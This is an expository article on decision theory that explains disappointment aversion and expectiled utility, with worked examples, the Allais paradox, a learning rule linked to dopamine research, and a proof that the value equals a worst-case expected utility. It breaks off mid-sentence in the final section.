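# Disappointment aversion and other certainty equivalents as worst-case expected utility

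## Acts, certainty equivalents and worst-case expectations

A certainty equivalent is the sure value that a person finds exactly as good as an uncertain prospect. Someone who is indifferent between 40 euros and a coin toss for 0 or 100 euros has a certainty equivalent of 40 for the toss. A rule that assigns a certainty equivalent to every prospect also ranks the prospects, so it can serve as a theory of choice under uncertainty. The best-known such rule is expected utility, which averages the utilities of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Many of its rivals are more cautious, and a good number of these can also be described as the lowest expected utility of the prospect over some set of probabilities, even though their original definitions look quite different. Such worst-case calculations belong to robust optimisation, the study of decisions that still perform well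 when the assumed probabilities are wrong.

The main case is expectiled utility, the modern form of the theory that Gul proposed in *A Theory of Disappointment Aversion* (1991). A disappointment-averse person knows the probabilities. She compares each outcome with the value she gave the whole prospect beforehand, and she weights shortfalls from that value more heavily than gains above it. A worst-case calculation over a suitable set of probabilities gives the same value for every prospect, even though the theory doesn't mention such a set.

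### States, acts and lotteries

A state of the world is a complete description of everything that matters to the decision and is unknown when the person chooses. An act is a function that assigns an outcome to each state. Bellini, Maccheroni and colleagues (2026), in *Disappointment Aversion and Expectiles*, give the example of someone who must commit to running, strength training or rock climbing before learning how busy the week will be. The states are a light, a moderate and a heavy schedule, and each activity is an act. The outcome of climbing is exhilaration in a light week and frustration in a heavy one, while running is tolerable in any week. Outcomes therefore need not be money. A utility function $u$ assigns a number to each outcome, so an act $X$ becomes a list of utilities $u(X)$, one for each state.

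Once the states have probabilities, every act generates a lottery, which is a probability distribution over outcomes with no record of which state gives which outcome. For example, suppose there are four equally likely states, in which the act $X$ has utilities 0, 3, 9 and 12. An act $Z$ with the same utilities in the opposite order has the same distribution of utilities as $X$, although the two acts differ in every state.

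| State | Probability | $X$ | $Z$ | Half $X$, half $Z$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4 | 0 | 12 | 6 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 3 | 9 | 6 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| 4 | 1/4 | 12 | 0 | 6 |

$X$ and $Z$ are the same lottery, with a mean of 6, but they are opposite acts. Someone who holds half of each gets 6 whatever happens, whereas someone who combines half of $X$ with half of another act that pays the same as $X$ in every state still faces 0, 3, 9 or 12. The lotteries don't show which of these situations a person is in, because they don't record whether two prospects do badly in the same states. For Bellini and colleagues, this is the decisive reason to work with acts, because their central axiom concerns pairs of acts that disappoint in exactly the same states and could not be stated for lotteries.

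### Certainty equivalents and three sources of caution

Not every preference has certainty equivalents, but two assumptions guarantee them. Bellini, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Disappointment concordance and duet expectiles*, consider acts that pay real numbers. They assume that preferences are continuous and that one act is strictly better than another if it pays more in some state and no less in any other. Each act $X$ then has exactly one sure number $c_X$ that is as good as $X$, and one act is at least as good as another exactly when its number is at least as high. When outcomes are money and utility is curved, the certainty equivalent in euros is the amount whose utility equals the value of the act. The payoffs of $X$ and $Z$ are already utilities, so each act's certainty equivalent is the same as its value, which is 6 for an expected-utility maximiser.

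The certainty equivalent also determines which states count as disappointing, namely those in which the act's outcome is worse than its certainty equivalent. These states therefore depend on the person as well as on the payoffs. The expected-utility maximiser is disappointed by $X$ in states 1 and 2. A very cautious person who values $X$ at 2 is disappointed only in state 1, because the outcome in state 2 is 3.

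A person may value a prospect below its average payoff for different reasons. One is a concave utility function, meaning that each extra euro adds less utility than the last. If utility is the square root of money, the toss for 0 or 100 euros has an expected utility of 5, which is the utility of 25 euros. This calculation leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the toss is worth less than its average payoff of 50 euros only because utility is concave.

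Giving bad results more weight than good ones lowers the value of a gamble even when utility is a straight line. The person who values the toss at 40 might give the worse side a weight of 0.6 and the better side 0.4, although she knows that the coin is fair. Suppose she and the person with square-root utility each own 100 euros and face a fair toss that adds or subtracts 1 euro. She would pay 20 cents to avoid it, and the person with square-root utility would pay about a quarter of a cent. At stakes of 10 euros, the amounts are 2 euros and roughly 25 cents. The discount for unequal weights is proportional to the stake, while the discount for curvature grows with the square of the stake and so nearly vanishes for small gambles. In *Lorenz Expected Utility Theory*, Gul and Pesendorfer (2023) build a family of rules that separates the two effects, with a utility index that plays the same role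 as in expected utility and another component for the attitude to small risks, which economists call first-order risk aversion.

Doubt about the probabilities is a third source. The classic example is Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 thought experiment, in which an urn holds red and black balls in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on a fair coin than on either colour. No single probability of red explains this, since at least one colour would then have a chance of one half or more, but a range of probabilities does. Suppose a winning bet pays 1 and the person allows the chance of red to be anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6. A bet on either colour is then worth 0.4 at worst, while a bet on the coin is worth 0.5.

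### The worst case over a set of probabilities

The calculation for the urn is an instance of maxmin expected utility, which Gilboa and Schmeidler introduced in the late 1980s. It evaluates an act by its lowest expected utility over a fixed set $\mathcal{C}$ of probabilities:

$$V(X)=\min_{Q\in\mathcal{C}}\ \mathbb{E}^{Q}[u(X)].$$

(Some related rules admit further probabilities but add a penalty for each.)

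Take the four-state example and a set with just two members. $P$ gives each state 1/4, and $Q$ gives the states 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Under $P$ the act $X$ has an expected utility of 6. Under $Q$ it has

$$0.4\cdot 0+0.3\cdot 3+0.2\cdot 9+0.1\cdot 12=3.9,$$

so the worst case for $X$ is 3.9. For $Z$ the two figures are 6 and 8.1, and the worst case is 6. The probability that does the damage differs from act to act: $Q$ for $X$ and $P$ for $Z$. For that reason the rule is not expected utility under some gloomier probability. It also ranks $Z$ above $X$, although the two are the same lottery under $P$. A person who was sure of $P$ and cared only about lotteries could never do that.

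That last observation helps to explain how a worst-case value can equal the value of a rule that involves no doubt. The pair $P$ and $Q$ is not symmetric across the states, because $Q$ makes state 1 likely and state 4 unlikely. If the set also contained the mirror image of $Q$, with probabilities 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, the worst-case value of $Z$ would drop to 3.9 as well. When swapping equally likely states leaves the set unchanged, an act's worst-case value depends only on its lottery, not on which of those states pay badly.

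Anna, Boris and Clara assign the same value to every bet on the coin. Anna trusts the coin to be fair and gives the worse side a weight of 0.6. Boris is unsure whether the chance of heads is 0.4 or 0.6 and takes the worst case, which gives the side that pays less a probability of 0.6. Clara has no idea about the coin, so she considers every probability from 0 to 1 and gives a weight of 0.6 to the lowest expectation and 0.4 to the highest. These expectations are the worse and better payoffs, so she gets the same value. We therefore can't distinguish the three by their bets on this coin. Testing whether someone doubts the odds requires a comparison like Ellsberg's, between bets with known odds and bets with unknown ones. Anna's weights give her no reason to prefer a coin she believes is fair to an urn in which she thinks red and black are equally likely.

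Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, concludes from cases like these that a worst-case formula is a compact redescription of behaviour, and that the beliefs behind behaviour can't be formally inferred from behaviour alone. He accepts a point he credits to Massimo Marinacci, that when a person's maxmin choices depend only on the distributions of acts under one probability, there is a strong argument for treating that probability as her belief. If it is her belief, the set of probabilities in the formula exaggerates her doubt. The set can also understate doubt. Clara chooses exactly as Boris does, but her doubt is far greater than his two probabilities suggest.

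A person is probabilistically sophisticated if she ranks acts only by their distributions under one probability and prefers better distributions. *A Rank-Dependent Theory for Decision under Risk and Ambiguity* calls such a probability a reference measure; we call it the reference probability and write it $P$. Expectiled utility has a reference probability. Its worst-case set consists of reweightings of $P$ and need not reflect any doubt about $P$.

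### What a characterisation theorem establishes

Formulas such as the worst-case rule contain a utility function and a set of probabilities, which nobody can observe directly, whereas choices are observable in principle. Gilboa, Postlewaite and colleagues (2019), in *What are axiomatizations good for?*, describe an axiomatisation as a theorem that links such formulas to choices by showing that choices satisfy a list of conditions (the axioms) if and only if they follow a given formula. Such theorems are also called representation or characterisation theorems. Checking that the formula satisfies the axioms is usually routine. The hard part is proving that anyone who obeys the axioms, for whatever reason, chooses as if by the formula.

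Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem uses two distinctive axioms besides completeness, transitivity, continuity and monotonicity. Certainty independence requires that the ranking of two acts stays the same when a person mixes both, in the same proportion, with the same sure outcome. Uncertainty aversion requires that a mixture of two equally good acts is at least as good as either of them. All six axioms hold if and only if the worst-case formula reproduces all the person's choices for some utility function and some closed, convex set of probabilities.

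Like most such theorems, this one includes a statement about uniqueness. The utility function is unique up to the choice of zero and unit, as with temperature scales, and the convex set is unique provided that the person is not indifferent between everything. Uniqueness requires convexity because adding every weighted average of $P$ and $Q$ to the pair changes no worst case, since the expected utility of an act under an average lies between its values under $P$ and $Q$. Choices can therefore identify the whole segment between $P$ and $Q$ but cannot show whether the person had only its endpoints in mind.

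An axiomatisation gives a list of separate conditions that one can accept, doubt or test one at a time. It does not make a theory fit the data any better because, as Gilboa and colleagues point out, a set of choices refutes the formula exactly when it refutes the axioms.

### Two lineages and one parameter

Expectiled utility draws on two lines of work, one in econometrics and one in decision theory, that had little contact for more than thirty years. In econometrics, Powell and Newey (1987), in *Asymmetric Least Squares Estimation and Testing*, fitted regression lines by penalising squared errors differently on either side of the line. They wanted estimates that behave like regression quantiles but are much simpler to calculate, and, as Abdous and Remillard recount, they called the resulting curves regression expectiles. Gul was concerned with the Allais paradox. In one version, people choose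 a sure prize over a gamble but switch to the gamble once both options carry the same large added chance of getting almost nothing, a reversal that expected utility rules out. Gul's theory of lotteries allows the reversal by adding one parameter, $\beta$. The theory defines a lottery's value only through an equation with that value on both sides. Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva (2020) gave the first explicit formula in *An explicit representation for disappointment aversion and other betweenness preferences*. Working with lotteries, Gul and Pesendorfer then showed that disappointment-averse preferences form part of the maxmin family. In 2024, Bellini, Mao and colleagues connected Gul's theory to econometrics by observing that his value is an expectile of utility, which to their knowledge nobody had recognised. The 2026 paper by Bellini, Maccheroni and colleagues rebuilt the theory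 for acts with outcomes of any kind.

The two traditions use different parameters for the same thing. An expectile of a random payoff $U$ is the value $v$ at which expected gains above $v$ balance expected shortfalls below it, with unequal weights on the two sides. Econometricians write the balance with a level $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, and decision theorists with the disappointment coefficient $\beta$, which can be any number above $-1$:

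$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}[(U-v)^+]=(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}[(v-U)^+],\qquad \mathbb{E}[(U-v)^+]=(1+\beta)\,\mathbb{E}[(v-U)^+].$$

Here $(\cdot)^+$ keeps a positive number and replaces a negative one by zero. Dividing the first equation by $\alpha$ gives $1+\beta=(1-\alpha)/\alpha$, and hence

$$\alpha=\frac{1}{2+\beta}.$$

Expected utility is the case $\beta=0$, or $\alpha=1/2$. A person with $\beta=1$ counts shortfalls double and has $\alpha=1/3$. Negative values of $\beta$ mean that a person gives extra weight to pleasant surprises. For a fair coin toss, $\alpha$ is the weight that the equation puts on the better side. Anna values the toss for 0 or 100 euros at 40 euros, so she has $\alpha=0.4$ and $\beta=0.5$.

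All values from here on are gains, so higher is better, caution lowers the value of an act, and the robust form of a cautious rule is a minimum over probabilities. Much of the literature on financial risk measures uses losses instead. The minimum then becomes a maximum, and an expectile at level $\alpha$ becomes the negative of the expectile at level $1-\alpha$. Disappointment aversion therefore corresponds to an expectile level below one half for gains and above one half for losses.

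## Computing the value of an act for a disappointment-averse decision maker

Gul's original definition doesn't balance gains against shortfalls. It adjusts the utility of each outcome and then takes an ordinary average, with the complication that the adjustment depends on the average itself. In the version for acts by Bellini and colleagues, the value of $X$ is the number $v$ that solves

$$v=\mathbb{E}[k_v(X)],\qquad k_v(x)=\begin{cases}\dfrac{u(x)+\beta v}{1+\beta} & \text{if } u(x)\ge v,\\[2mm] u(x) & \text{if } u(x)<v.\end{cases}$$

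Disappointing outcomes keep their full utility, and when $\beta$ is positive the better outcomes lose some of theirs. This still captures disappointment aversion because only relative weights matter. Dividing every gain by $1+\beta$ gives the same solution as multiplying every shortfall by $1+\beta$.

### From Gul's equation to the balance equation

Write $U$ for the random utility $u(X)$. The upper line of Gul's adjustment equals $v+(U-v)/(1+\beta)$, and the lower line equals $v-(v-U)$. Each is $v$ plus a correction, so a single formula covers both:

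$$k_v(X)=v+\frac{(U-v)^+}{1+\beta}-(v-U)^+.$$

Gul's equation requires the expectation of this expression to equal $v$. The two $v$'s cancel, which leaves

$$0=\frac{\mathbb{E}[(U-v)^+]}{1+\beta}-\mathbb{E}[(v-U)^+],$$

and multiplying by $1+\beta$, which is positive, gives the balance equation

$$\mathbb{E}[(U-v)^+]=(1+\beta)\,\mathbb{E}[(v-U)^+].$$

Every step is reversible, so the two equations have the same solutions. Bellini and colleagues call the expectation on the left "expected elation" and the one on the right "expected disappointment".

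In the four-state example, the act $X$ has equally likely utilities 0, 3, 9 and 12. A person with $\beta=1$ values it at 4.5, because the gains above 4.5 are 4.5 and 7.5, which total 12, twice the total of the shortfalls, 4.5 and 1.5. Gul's equation gives the same value. It replaces 9 with 6.75 and 12 with 8.25, and the average of 0, 3, 6.75 and 8.25 is 4.5.

A third way of writing the equation shows what disappointment costs. The difference between expected utility and $v$ is always expected elation minus expected disappointment. At the solution, elation is $1+\beta$ times disappointment, and therefore

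$$v=\mathbb{E}[U]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}[(v-U)^+].$$

The value is expected utility minus a penalty of $\beta$ times expected disappointment. For $X$, expected utility is 6 and the penalty is 1.5, so the value is 4.5. All three versions still have $v$ on both sides, and Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues remark that this may have limited the use of the theory.

### Why there is exactly one solution

An equation of this kind could in principle have no solution or several. To see that it has exactly one, look at the excess of elation over weighted disappointment,

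$$h(v)=\mathbb{E}[(U-v)^+]-(1+\beta)\,\mathbb{E}[(v-U)^+].$$

Raising $v$ shrinks the gains and enlarges the shortfalls, so $h$ falls continuously, with a slope always at least as steep as the smaller of 1 and $1+\beta$. When $v$ is the worst possible utility, $h$ cannot be negative because there are no shortfalls, and when $v$ is the best, $h$ cannot be positive because there are no gains. So $h$ crosses zero exactly once between the two. If the utilities have no best or worst value, this still holds if and only if their mean is finite, as Daouia, Stupfler and Usseglio-Carleve (2024) point out in *An expectile computation cookbook*.

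A larger disappointment coefficient $\beta$ lowers $h$ wherever there are shortfalls, so the crossing point moves down from the mean at $\beta=0$ towards the worst outcome as $\beta$ grows without limit. The value of $X$ is 4.5 at $\beta=1$, 3 at $\beta=4$ and 2 at $\beta=8$, so the very cautious person who values $X$ at 2 has $\beta=8$. From $\beta=4$ upwards, an outcome of 3 no longer disappoints. A more disappointment-averse person is therefore disappointed in fewer states, though each shortfall weighs more.

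### The value as a forecast

Someone who must summarise an uncertain utility by one number might choose the number with the smallest average squared error. That number is the mean. If errors count more when the utility turns out lower than the forecast, the best forecast lies below the mean, and with the right weights it is the expectiled utility. Define the loss from an error $s=U-v$ as

$$\ell_\beta(s)=(s^+)^2+(1+\beta)\,\big((-s)^+\big)^2.$$

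If $U^2$ has a finite mean, Powell and Newey's results imply that the value of the act is the $v$ that minimises $\mathbb{E}[\ell_\beta(U-v)]$. This is because the derivative of the expected loss with respect to $v$ is $-2h(v)$, so the loss falls while $h$ is positive and rises once $h$ is negative. For $X$ and $\beta=1$, the expected loss is 33.75 at the mean of 6, 30.375 at 4.5 and 30.75 at 4.

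The act's value is the forecast that minimises the loss, not the minimum loss itself. A sure utility of 0 can be forecast perfectly, with no loss, but it is clearly worse than $X$, which never yields less than 0 and usually yields more. So the decision maker does not choose acts to minimise this loss. Bellini and colleagues interpret the minimisation as something she does separately for each act, when she looks for the sure level of utility that best stands in for it and anticipates that shortfalls will hurt more than good surprises please.

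### An exact procedure for finitely many outcomes

The balance equation is awkward only because we don't know in advance which outcomes lie below $v$. A guess about that removes the positive parts and leaves a linear equation. This gives a procedure that finds the exact value:

1. Sort the possible utilities as $a_1<a_2<\dots<a_n$, with probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_n$.
2. Guess that the lowest $k$ of them disappoint.
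3. Solve the balance equation under that guess, which gives

$$v_k=\frac{(1+\beta)\sum_{i\le k}p_ia_i+\sum_{i>k}p_ia_i}{(1+\beta)\sum_{i\le k}p_i+\sum_{i>k}p_i}.$$

4. Check that $a_k<v_k\le a_{k+1}$. If this fails, try another $k$.

Daouia and colleagues prove that exactly one cut passes the test, so with $n$ outcomes there are at most $n-1$ cuts to try. An outcome exactly equal to the value can go on either side, because its distance from $v$ is zero. With $\beta=1$, the act $X$ has three possible cuts:

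| Guess: outcomes that disappoint | Solution | Outcomes below the solution | Does the guess hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24/5 = 4.8 | 0, 3 | No |
| 0, 3 | 27/6 = 4.5 | 0, 3 | Yes |
| 0, 3, 9 | 36/7 ≈ 5.14 | 0, 3 | No |

The correct guess also gives the lowest of the three numbers, which is the fact behind the worst-case form of the rule.

Gul's own formula for lotteries has the same structure as step 3. As Bellini and colleagues recall in their 2024 paper, Gul splits a lottery into an elating part and a disappointing part. If the elating part has probability $\lambda$, its average utility gets the weight $\lambda/(1+\beta(1-\lambda))$, and the average utility of the disappointing part gets the remaining weight. For $X$, the averages are 10.5 and 1.5 and the weights are 1/3 and 2/3, which again gives 4.5.

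Trying every cut is tedious when there are thousands of outcomes. A quicker method starts with any number, treats the outcomes at or below it as disappointing, solves the linear equation, and uses the solution as the next starting point. Starting at 10, the outcomes 0, 3 and 9 count as disappointing and the solution is 5.14. Only 0 and 3 lie below 5.14, so the next solution is 4.5, and repeating the step gives 4.5 again. Starting at 1 leads to 4.8 and then to 4.5. Statistical software already used this method, but Ha, Hamel and Kostner (2025) could find no existing general proof that it converges, and supplied one in *Computing expectiles via fixed point iterations*. When $\beta$ is positive, every number after the starting one is at least as high as the true value, and the sequence never rises after the first step. With $N$ distinct, equally likely outcomes, it reaches the exact value in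 at most $N$ steps.

Continuous distributions rarely allow an exact formula. For some Pareto distributions, which describe quantities with a few very large values, the balance equation becomes a polynomial equation of degree five or more, for which there is no general formula using roots. Daouia and colleagues use Newton's method, which replaces $h$ by its tangent at the current guess and moves to where the tangent crosses zero. This amounts to the same guess-and-solve step. For distributions with a continuous density, it converges quadratically, so the number of correct digits roughly doubles with each step near the solution.

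### How the rule produces the Allais pattern

For an act with only two outcomes the cut is obvious, since the worse outcome must be the disappointing one. If the better outcome has utility $a$ and probability $p$ and the worse one has utility $b$, the value is

$$v=\frac{p\,a+(1+\beta)(1-p)\,b}{1+\beta(1-p)}.$$

This formula is enough to explain the common-ratio version of the Allais paradox, which Gul set out to explain. Offered either 3000 euros for sure or an 80% chance of 4000 euros and nothing otherwise, many people take the sure amount. When the same people are then offered a 25% chance of 3000 or a 20% chance of 4000, many choose the chance of 4000. The second pair divides each chance of winning in the first by four, so the ratio of the two chances is unchanged.

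Expected utility cannot produce both choices under any utility function. With the utility of nothing set to zero, taking the sure 3000 means that $u(3000) > 0.8\,u(4000)$. Preferring the 20% chance of 4000 means that $0.2\,u(4000) > 0.25\,u(3000)$, and multiplying by four gives $0.8\,u(4000) > u(3000)$, which contradicts the first inequality.

Disappointment aversion can produce both choices even if utility is linear in money. The values are then as follows, in euros:

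| $\beta$ | 3000 for sure | 80% chance of 4000 | 25% chance of 3000 | 20% chance of 4000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3000 | 3200 | 750 | 800 |
| 1/3 | 3000 | 3000 | 600 | 632 |
| 1 | 3000 | 2667 | 429 | 444 |

The 80% gamble is worth $3200/(1+0.2\beta)$, which drops below 3000 as soon as $\beta$ exceeds 1/3. In the other pair, the larger prize is better when

$$\frac{800}{1+0.8\beta}>\frac{750}{1+0.75\beta}.$$

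Cross-multiplying gives $800+600\beta>750+600\beta$. The terms in $\beta$ cancel, so the 20% chance of 4000 has the higher value for every $\beta$ above $-1$. In the first pair, only the gamble can disappoint, so only the gamble is penalized. In the second pair, the options disappoint with probabilities of 75% and 80%, so the penalties are nearly equal.

With curved utility the result depends on the ratio $r=u(3000)/u(4000)$, where the utility of nothing is still zero. Both choices occur together exactly when

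$$\frac{0.8}{1+0.2\beta}<r<\frac{0.8\,(1+0.75\beta)}{1+0.8\beta}.$$

The ratio can lie between these bounds only if $\beta$ is positive, which fits Gul's identification of Allais-type behaviour with positive $\beta$. But a positive $\beta$ is not sufficient. The upper bound never exceeds 0.8 for a disappointment-averse person, while square-root utility has a ratio of about 0.87. Someone with that utility function therefore prefers the 25% chance of 3000 however large her $\beta$, and never makes the switch. A person can show the pattern at these stakes only if her utility is fairly close to linear.

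### Learning the value from experience

The calculations so far assume that the person knows the probabilities. She can also reach the same value without knowing or even estimating them, if she experiences the act often enough. Let $V_t$ be her estimate after $t$ trials and $U_{t+1}$ the utility she receives next. She moves her estimate towards what she received, and moves it $1+\beta$ times as far when the surprise is negative:

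$$V_{t+1}=V_t+\eta_t\Big[(U_{t+1}-V_t)^+-(1+\beta)\,(V_t-U_{t+1})^+\Big].$$

The positive number $\eta_t$ scales each step. Suppose that $\beta=1$, the act is $X$ and the current estimate is 6. The four outcomes move the estimate by $-12$, $-6$, $3$ and $6$ times $\eta_t$. The average move is $-2.25\,\eta_t$, so the estimate tends to fall. At an estimate of 4.5, the moves are $-9$, $-3$, $4.5$ and $7.5$ times $\eta_t$, which average zero. In general, the average move is $\eta_t h(V_t)$, which is zero only when $V_t$ is the expectile.

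An average move of zero doesn't guarantee that the estimate settles down, because each single outcome still pushes it one way or the other. The November 2026 version of the paper by Bellini and colleagues proves that it does settle. If the utilities are bounded and come from independent draws of one distribution, and the step sizes satisfy

$$\sum_{t}\eta_t=\infty\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sum_{t}\eta_t^2<\infty,$$

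then $V_t$ converges to the expectile almost surely, that is, with probability one. The first condition keeps the steps large enough in total to overcome any bad starting estimate. The second makes them shrink fast enough for the random pushes to die out. Steps of $1/(t+1)$ satisfy both conditions. Steps of constant size violate the second, and the estimate then goes on fluctuating around the expectile. Bellini and colleagues suggest $\eta_t=\eta_0T/(T+t)$, where $T$ is the number of trials after which the step size has halved.

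The proof tracks the squared distance $Z_t^2$ between the estimate and the expectile. Once the steps are small, each new estimate is a weighted average of the previous estimate and the latest utility, so all estimates stay within a bounded range. Because $h$ has a slope of at least $\mu=\min(1,1+\beta)$ in size, the average move points towards the expectile with a strength that is at least proportional to the distance. Expanding the square then gives

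$$\mathbb{E}[Z_{t+1}^2\mid\text{past}]\le Z_t^2-2\mu\eta_tZ_t^2+C\eta_t^2,$$

where the constant $C$ limits the effect of noise. The noise terms have a finite sum, by the second condition on the steps. A theorem that Robbins and Siegmund published in 1971 now implies that $Z_t^2$ converges almost surely to some limit and that $\sum_t\eta_tZ_t^2$ is finite. If the limit were positive, that sum would eventually behave like a positive multiple of $\sum_t\eta_t$, which is infinite. So the limit must be zero.

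The theorem assumes that the distribution stays fixed. If it shifts after many trials, a learner with shrinking steps will adjust slowly. The theorem also covers only one act at a time, whereas *Reference Points and Learning* (Beggs 2021) had already proved convergence for a decision maker who moves among finitely many states over time, with Gul's certainty equivalent as a special case.

### What dopamine neurons have to do with it

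The learning rule resembles a standard account of how brains learn about reward. Certain dopamine neurons in the midbrain fire more when a reward is better than expected and less when it is worse, so their activity looks like the surprise $U_{t+1}-V_t$. In the classical account, positive and negative surprises have equal weight and all cells use the same prediction, the mean. Dabney, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2020), in *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning*, proposed instead that the weights differ from cell to cell. Cells that overweight positive surprises would have optimistic predictions, the others would have pessimistic ones, and together the predictions would describe the whole distribution of rewards.

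They tested this on recordings from mice that received one of seven amounts of liquid at random, from 0.1 to 20 microlitres. For each cell they estimated a reversal point, the amount at which its response rises from below its baseline to above it. The reversal points ranged from between the two smallest rewards to between the two largest, whereas they would have agreed apart from noise if every cell used the mean. A reward of 5 microlitres raised firing significantly in 13 of 40 cells and lowered it significantly in 10. The differences were stable, since reversal points from a random half of the data predicted those from the other half.

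The slopes of the cells' responses provide the closest link to expectiles. Dabney and colleagues measured how steeply each cell responds above and below its reversal point, and divided the upper slope by the sum of the two. If these slopes are the weights in the learning rule, the ratio is the expectile level $\alpha = 1/(2+\beta)$. Cells with higher ratios had higher reversal points, as the balance equation predicts. This is good evidence that asymmetric weights and shifted predictions occur together in individual cells.

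It is much weaker evidence that mice are disappointment-averse. The average ratio was 0.48, which corresponds to a $\beta$ of only about 0.08, and many cells lay significantly above or below the average. Together, cells with different levels carry information about the whole distribution, from which an animal could in principle calculate the mean, a low expectile or something else. The mice also had no gambles to choose between, since a cue simply preceded each reward. In a second task, where cues signalled different chances of a reward, a cell's optimism was unrelated to how the mouse licked in anticipation. That result helps to rule out changes in the animal's overall expectations as an explanation for the differences between cells, but it also means that the cells' optimism had no measured effect on behaviour.

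Some other findings come closer to a single, cautious coefficient. Beggs reports a 2012 study by Niv and colleagues in which a learning rule with extra weight on negative surprises fit human brain scans better than a symmetric rule, even when the symmetric rule had a curved utility function. Bellini and colleagues cite a 2004 study by Frank and colleagues in which patients with Parkinson's disease learned more from bad outcomes when off their medication and more from good ones when on it. This suggests that the relative weight on good and bad surprises can change within a person, whereas $\beta$ in Gul's theory is a fixed trait.

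Which dopamine cells an animal uses for a decision may matter as much as the average over all of them. *Distributional coding of associative learning in discrete populations of midbrain dopamine neurons* groups the cells by their probable target area in the striatum, a region deep in the forebrain, and fits positive and negative learning rates to them. In simulations, the groups for two of the target areas consistently underestimated rewards, as a learner with a positive $\beta$ would. An animal that relied on those groups would undervalue gambles, even if dopamine cells as a whole were close to neutral.

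## Rewriting that value as a worst-case expectation

When the person with $\beta=1$ valued $X$ by trying every cut, the correct cut gave the lowest of the three numbers. Each cut corresponds to a change in the reference probability $P$. For any $\beta\ge 0$, the value of an act is its lowest expected utility over all changes of this kind, including many that no cut produces.

### Inflating the odds of one event

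Choose an event $D$ and multiply its odds by $1+\beta$, but keep all probabilities conditional on $D$ or on its complement as they were. The result is a reweighted reference probability $Q_D$. Its density relative to $P$, which is the factor by which the probability of each state changes, is

$$\frac{dQ_D}{dP}=\begin{cases}\dfrac{1+\beta}{1+\beta P(D)} & \text{on } D,\\[3mm] \dfrac{1}{1+\beta P(D)} & \text{off } D.\end{cases}$$

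The denominator keeps the total probability at one. Bellini and colleagues prove that if $\beta\ge 0$ and the utility $u(X)$ has a finite mean, the expectiled utility $v$ of the act satisfies

$$v=\min_{D}\ \mathbb{E}^{Q_D}[u(X)],$$

where $D$ ranges over all events. The minimum occurs when $D$ is the set of disappointing states, those with $u(X)<v$.

Richard Jeffrey proposed this way of changing probabilities in 1965. It makes $D$ more likely, whereas ordinary Bayesian conditioning on $D$ makes it certain. Suppose that $D$ is rain, that $P$ gives it a chance of 1/4, and that half of all rain is heavy. With $\beta=1$, the odds of rain rise from 1:3 to 2:3, so its chance becomes 2/5, while the share of rain that is heavy stays at half.

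Bellini and colleagues interpret the formula as a game against Nature, an imaginary opponent who tries to minimize the person's expected utility. The person picks an act, and Nature then picks one event and multiplies its odds by $1+\beta$.

Nature's best choice is not obvious, because raising the probability of one state lowers that of others. Suppose it has chosen $D$, which gives an expected utility of $w$, and is considering whether to add a state with probability $p$ and utility $a$. The new expected utility would be

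$$\frac{(1+\beta P(D))\,w+\beta p\,a}{1+\beta P(D)+\beta p}.$$

This is a weighted average of $w$ and $a$, so adding the state helps Nature only if $a$ is below $w$. By the same reasoning, Nature should drop any state whose utility is above the current expectation. Nature can do no better when $D$ contains every state whose utility is below the expectation under $Q_D$ and no state whose utility is above it.

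### The proof

Write $U=u(X)$ and let $D$ be the set of disappointing states. Off $D$, the difference $U-v$ equals $(U-v)^+$, and on $D$ it equals $-(v-U)^+$. Therefore

$$\mathbb{E}^{Q_D}[U-v]=\frac{\mathbb{E}[(U-v)^+]-(1+\beta)\,\mathbb{E}[(v-U)^+]}{1+\beta P(D)}.$$

The balance equation makes the numerator zero, so the expected utility under this reweighting is exactly $v$.

It remains to show that Nature can't do better. Let $Q$ be any probability with a density $\varphi$ whose largest value is at most $1+\beta$ times its smallest value $m$, ignoring states with a total probability of zero. Gains then have a weight of at least $m$, and shortfalls have a weight of at most $(1+\beta)m$. Hence

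$$\begin{aligned}\mathbb{E}^{Q}[U-v]&=\mathbb{E}[\varphi\,(U-v)^+]-\mathbb{E}[\varphi\,(v-U)^+]\\&\ge m\,\mathbb{E}[(U-v)^+]-(1+\beta)\,m\,\mathbb{E}[(v-U)^+]=0,\end{aligned}$$

where the last step is the balance equation multiplied by $m$. So the expected utility under $Q$ is at least $v$. Every $Q_D$ satisfies the condition on the density, because its density either takes two values in the ratio $1+\beta$ or is constant. This completes the proof.

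The inequality holds with equality only if the density is $m$ where $U$ is above $v$ and $(1+\beta)m$ where $U$ is below $v$. If the act yields exactly $v$ with probability zero, these conditions determine the worst-case probability, so Nature has only one best choice. States that yield exactly $v$ can have any density between $m$ and $(1+\beta)m$.

For $X$, with equally likely utilities 0, 3, 9 and 12, and $\beta=1$, some of Nature's options are as follows:

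| Inflated states | Probabilities of states 1 to 4 | Expected utility of $X$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 6 |
| 1 | 2/5, 1/5, 1/5, 1/5 | 4.8 |
| 1, 2 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 | 4.5 |
| 1, 3 | 1/3, 1/6, 1/3, 1/6 | 5.5 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 2/7, 2/7, 2/7, 1/7 | 36/7 ≈ 5.14 |
| 4 | 1/5, 1/5, 1/5, 2/5 | 7.2 |

If Nature inflates only state 1, the expectation is 4.8. State 2 has a utility of 3, which is below 4.8, so inflating it as well lowers the expectation. Adding state 3, which has a utility of 9, would raise the expectation again. Inflating all four states would restore $P$.

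Solving the balance equation for a guessed set of disappointing outcomes is the same as taking the expectation under the matching reweighting, so the numbers 4.8, 4.5 and 36/7 are the solutions for the three cuts. For the same reason, every number after the starting point in the guess-and-solve method that Ha and colleagues studied is an expectation under some reweighting, so none can be below the minimum.

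### A ball around the reference probability

The second half of the proof used only the ratio between the largest and smallest values of the density. Nature could therefore choose from a much larger set than the reweightings, and the value would still be $v$. That larger set is a ball in the Hilbert projective distance, which is the range of the logarithm of the density:

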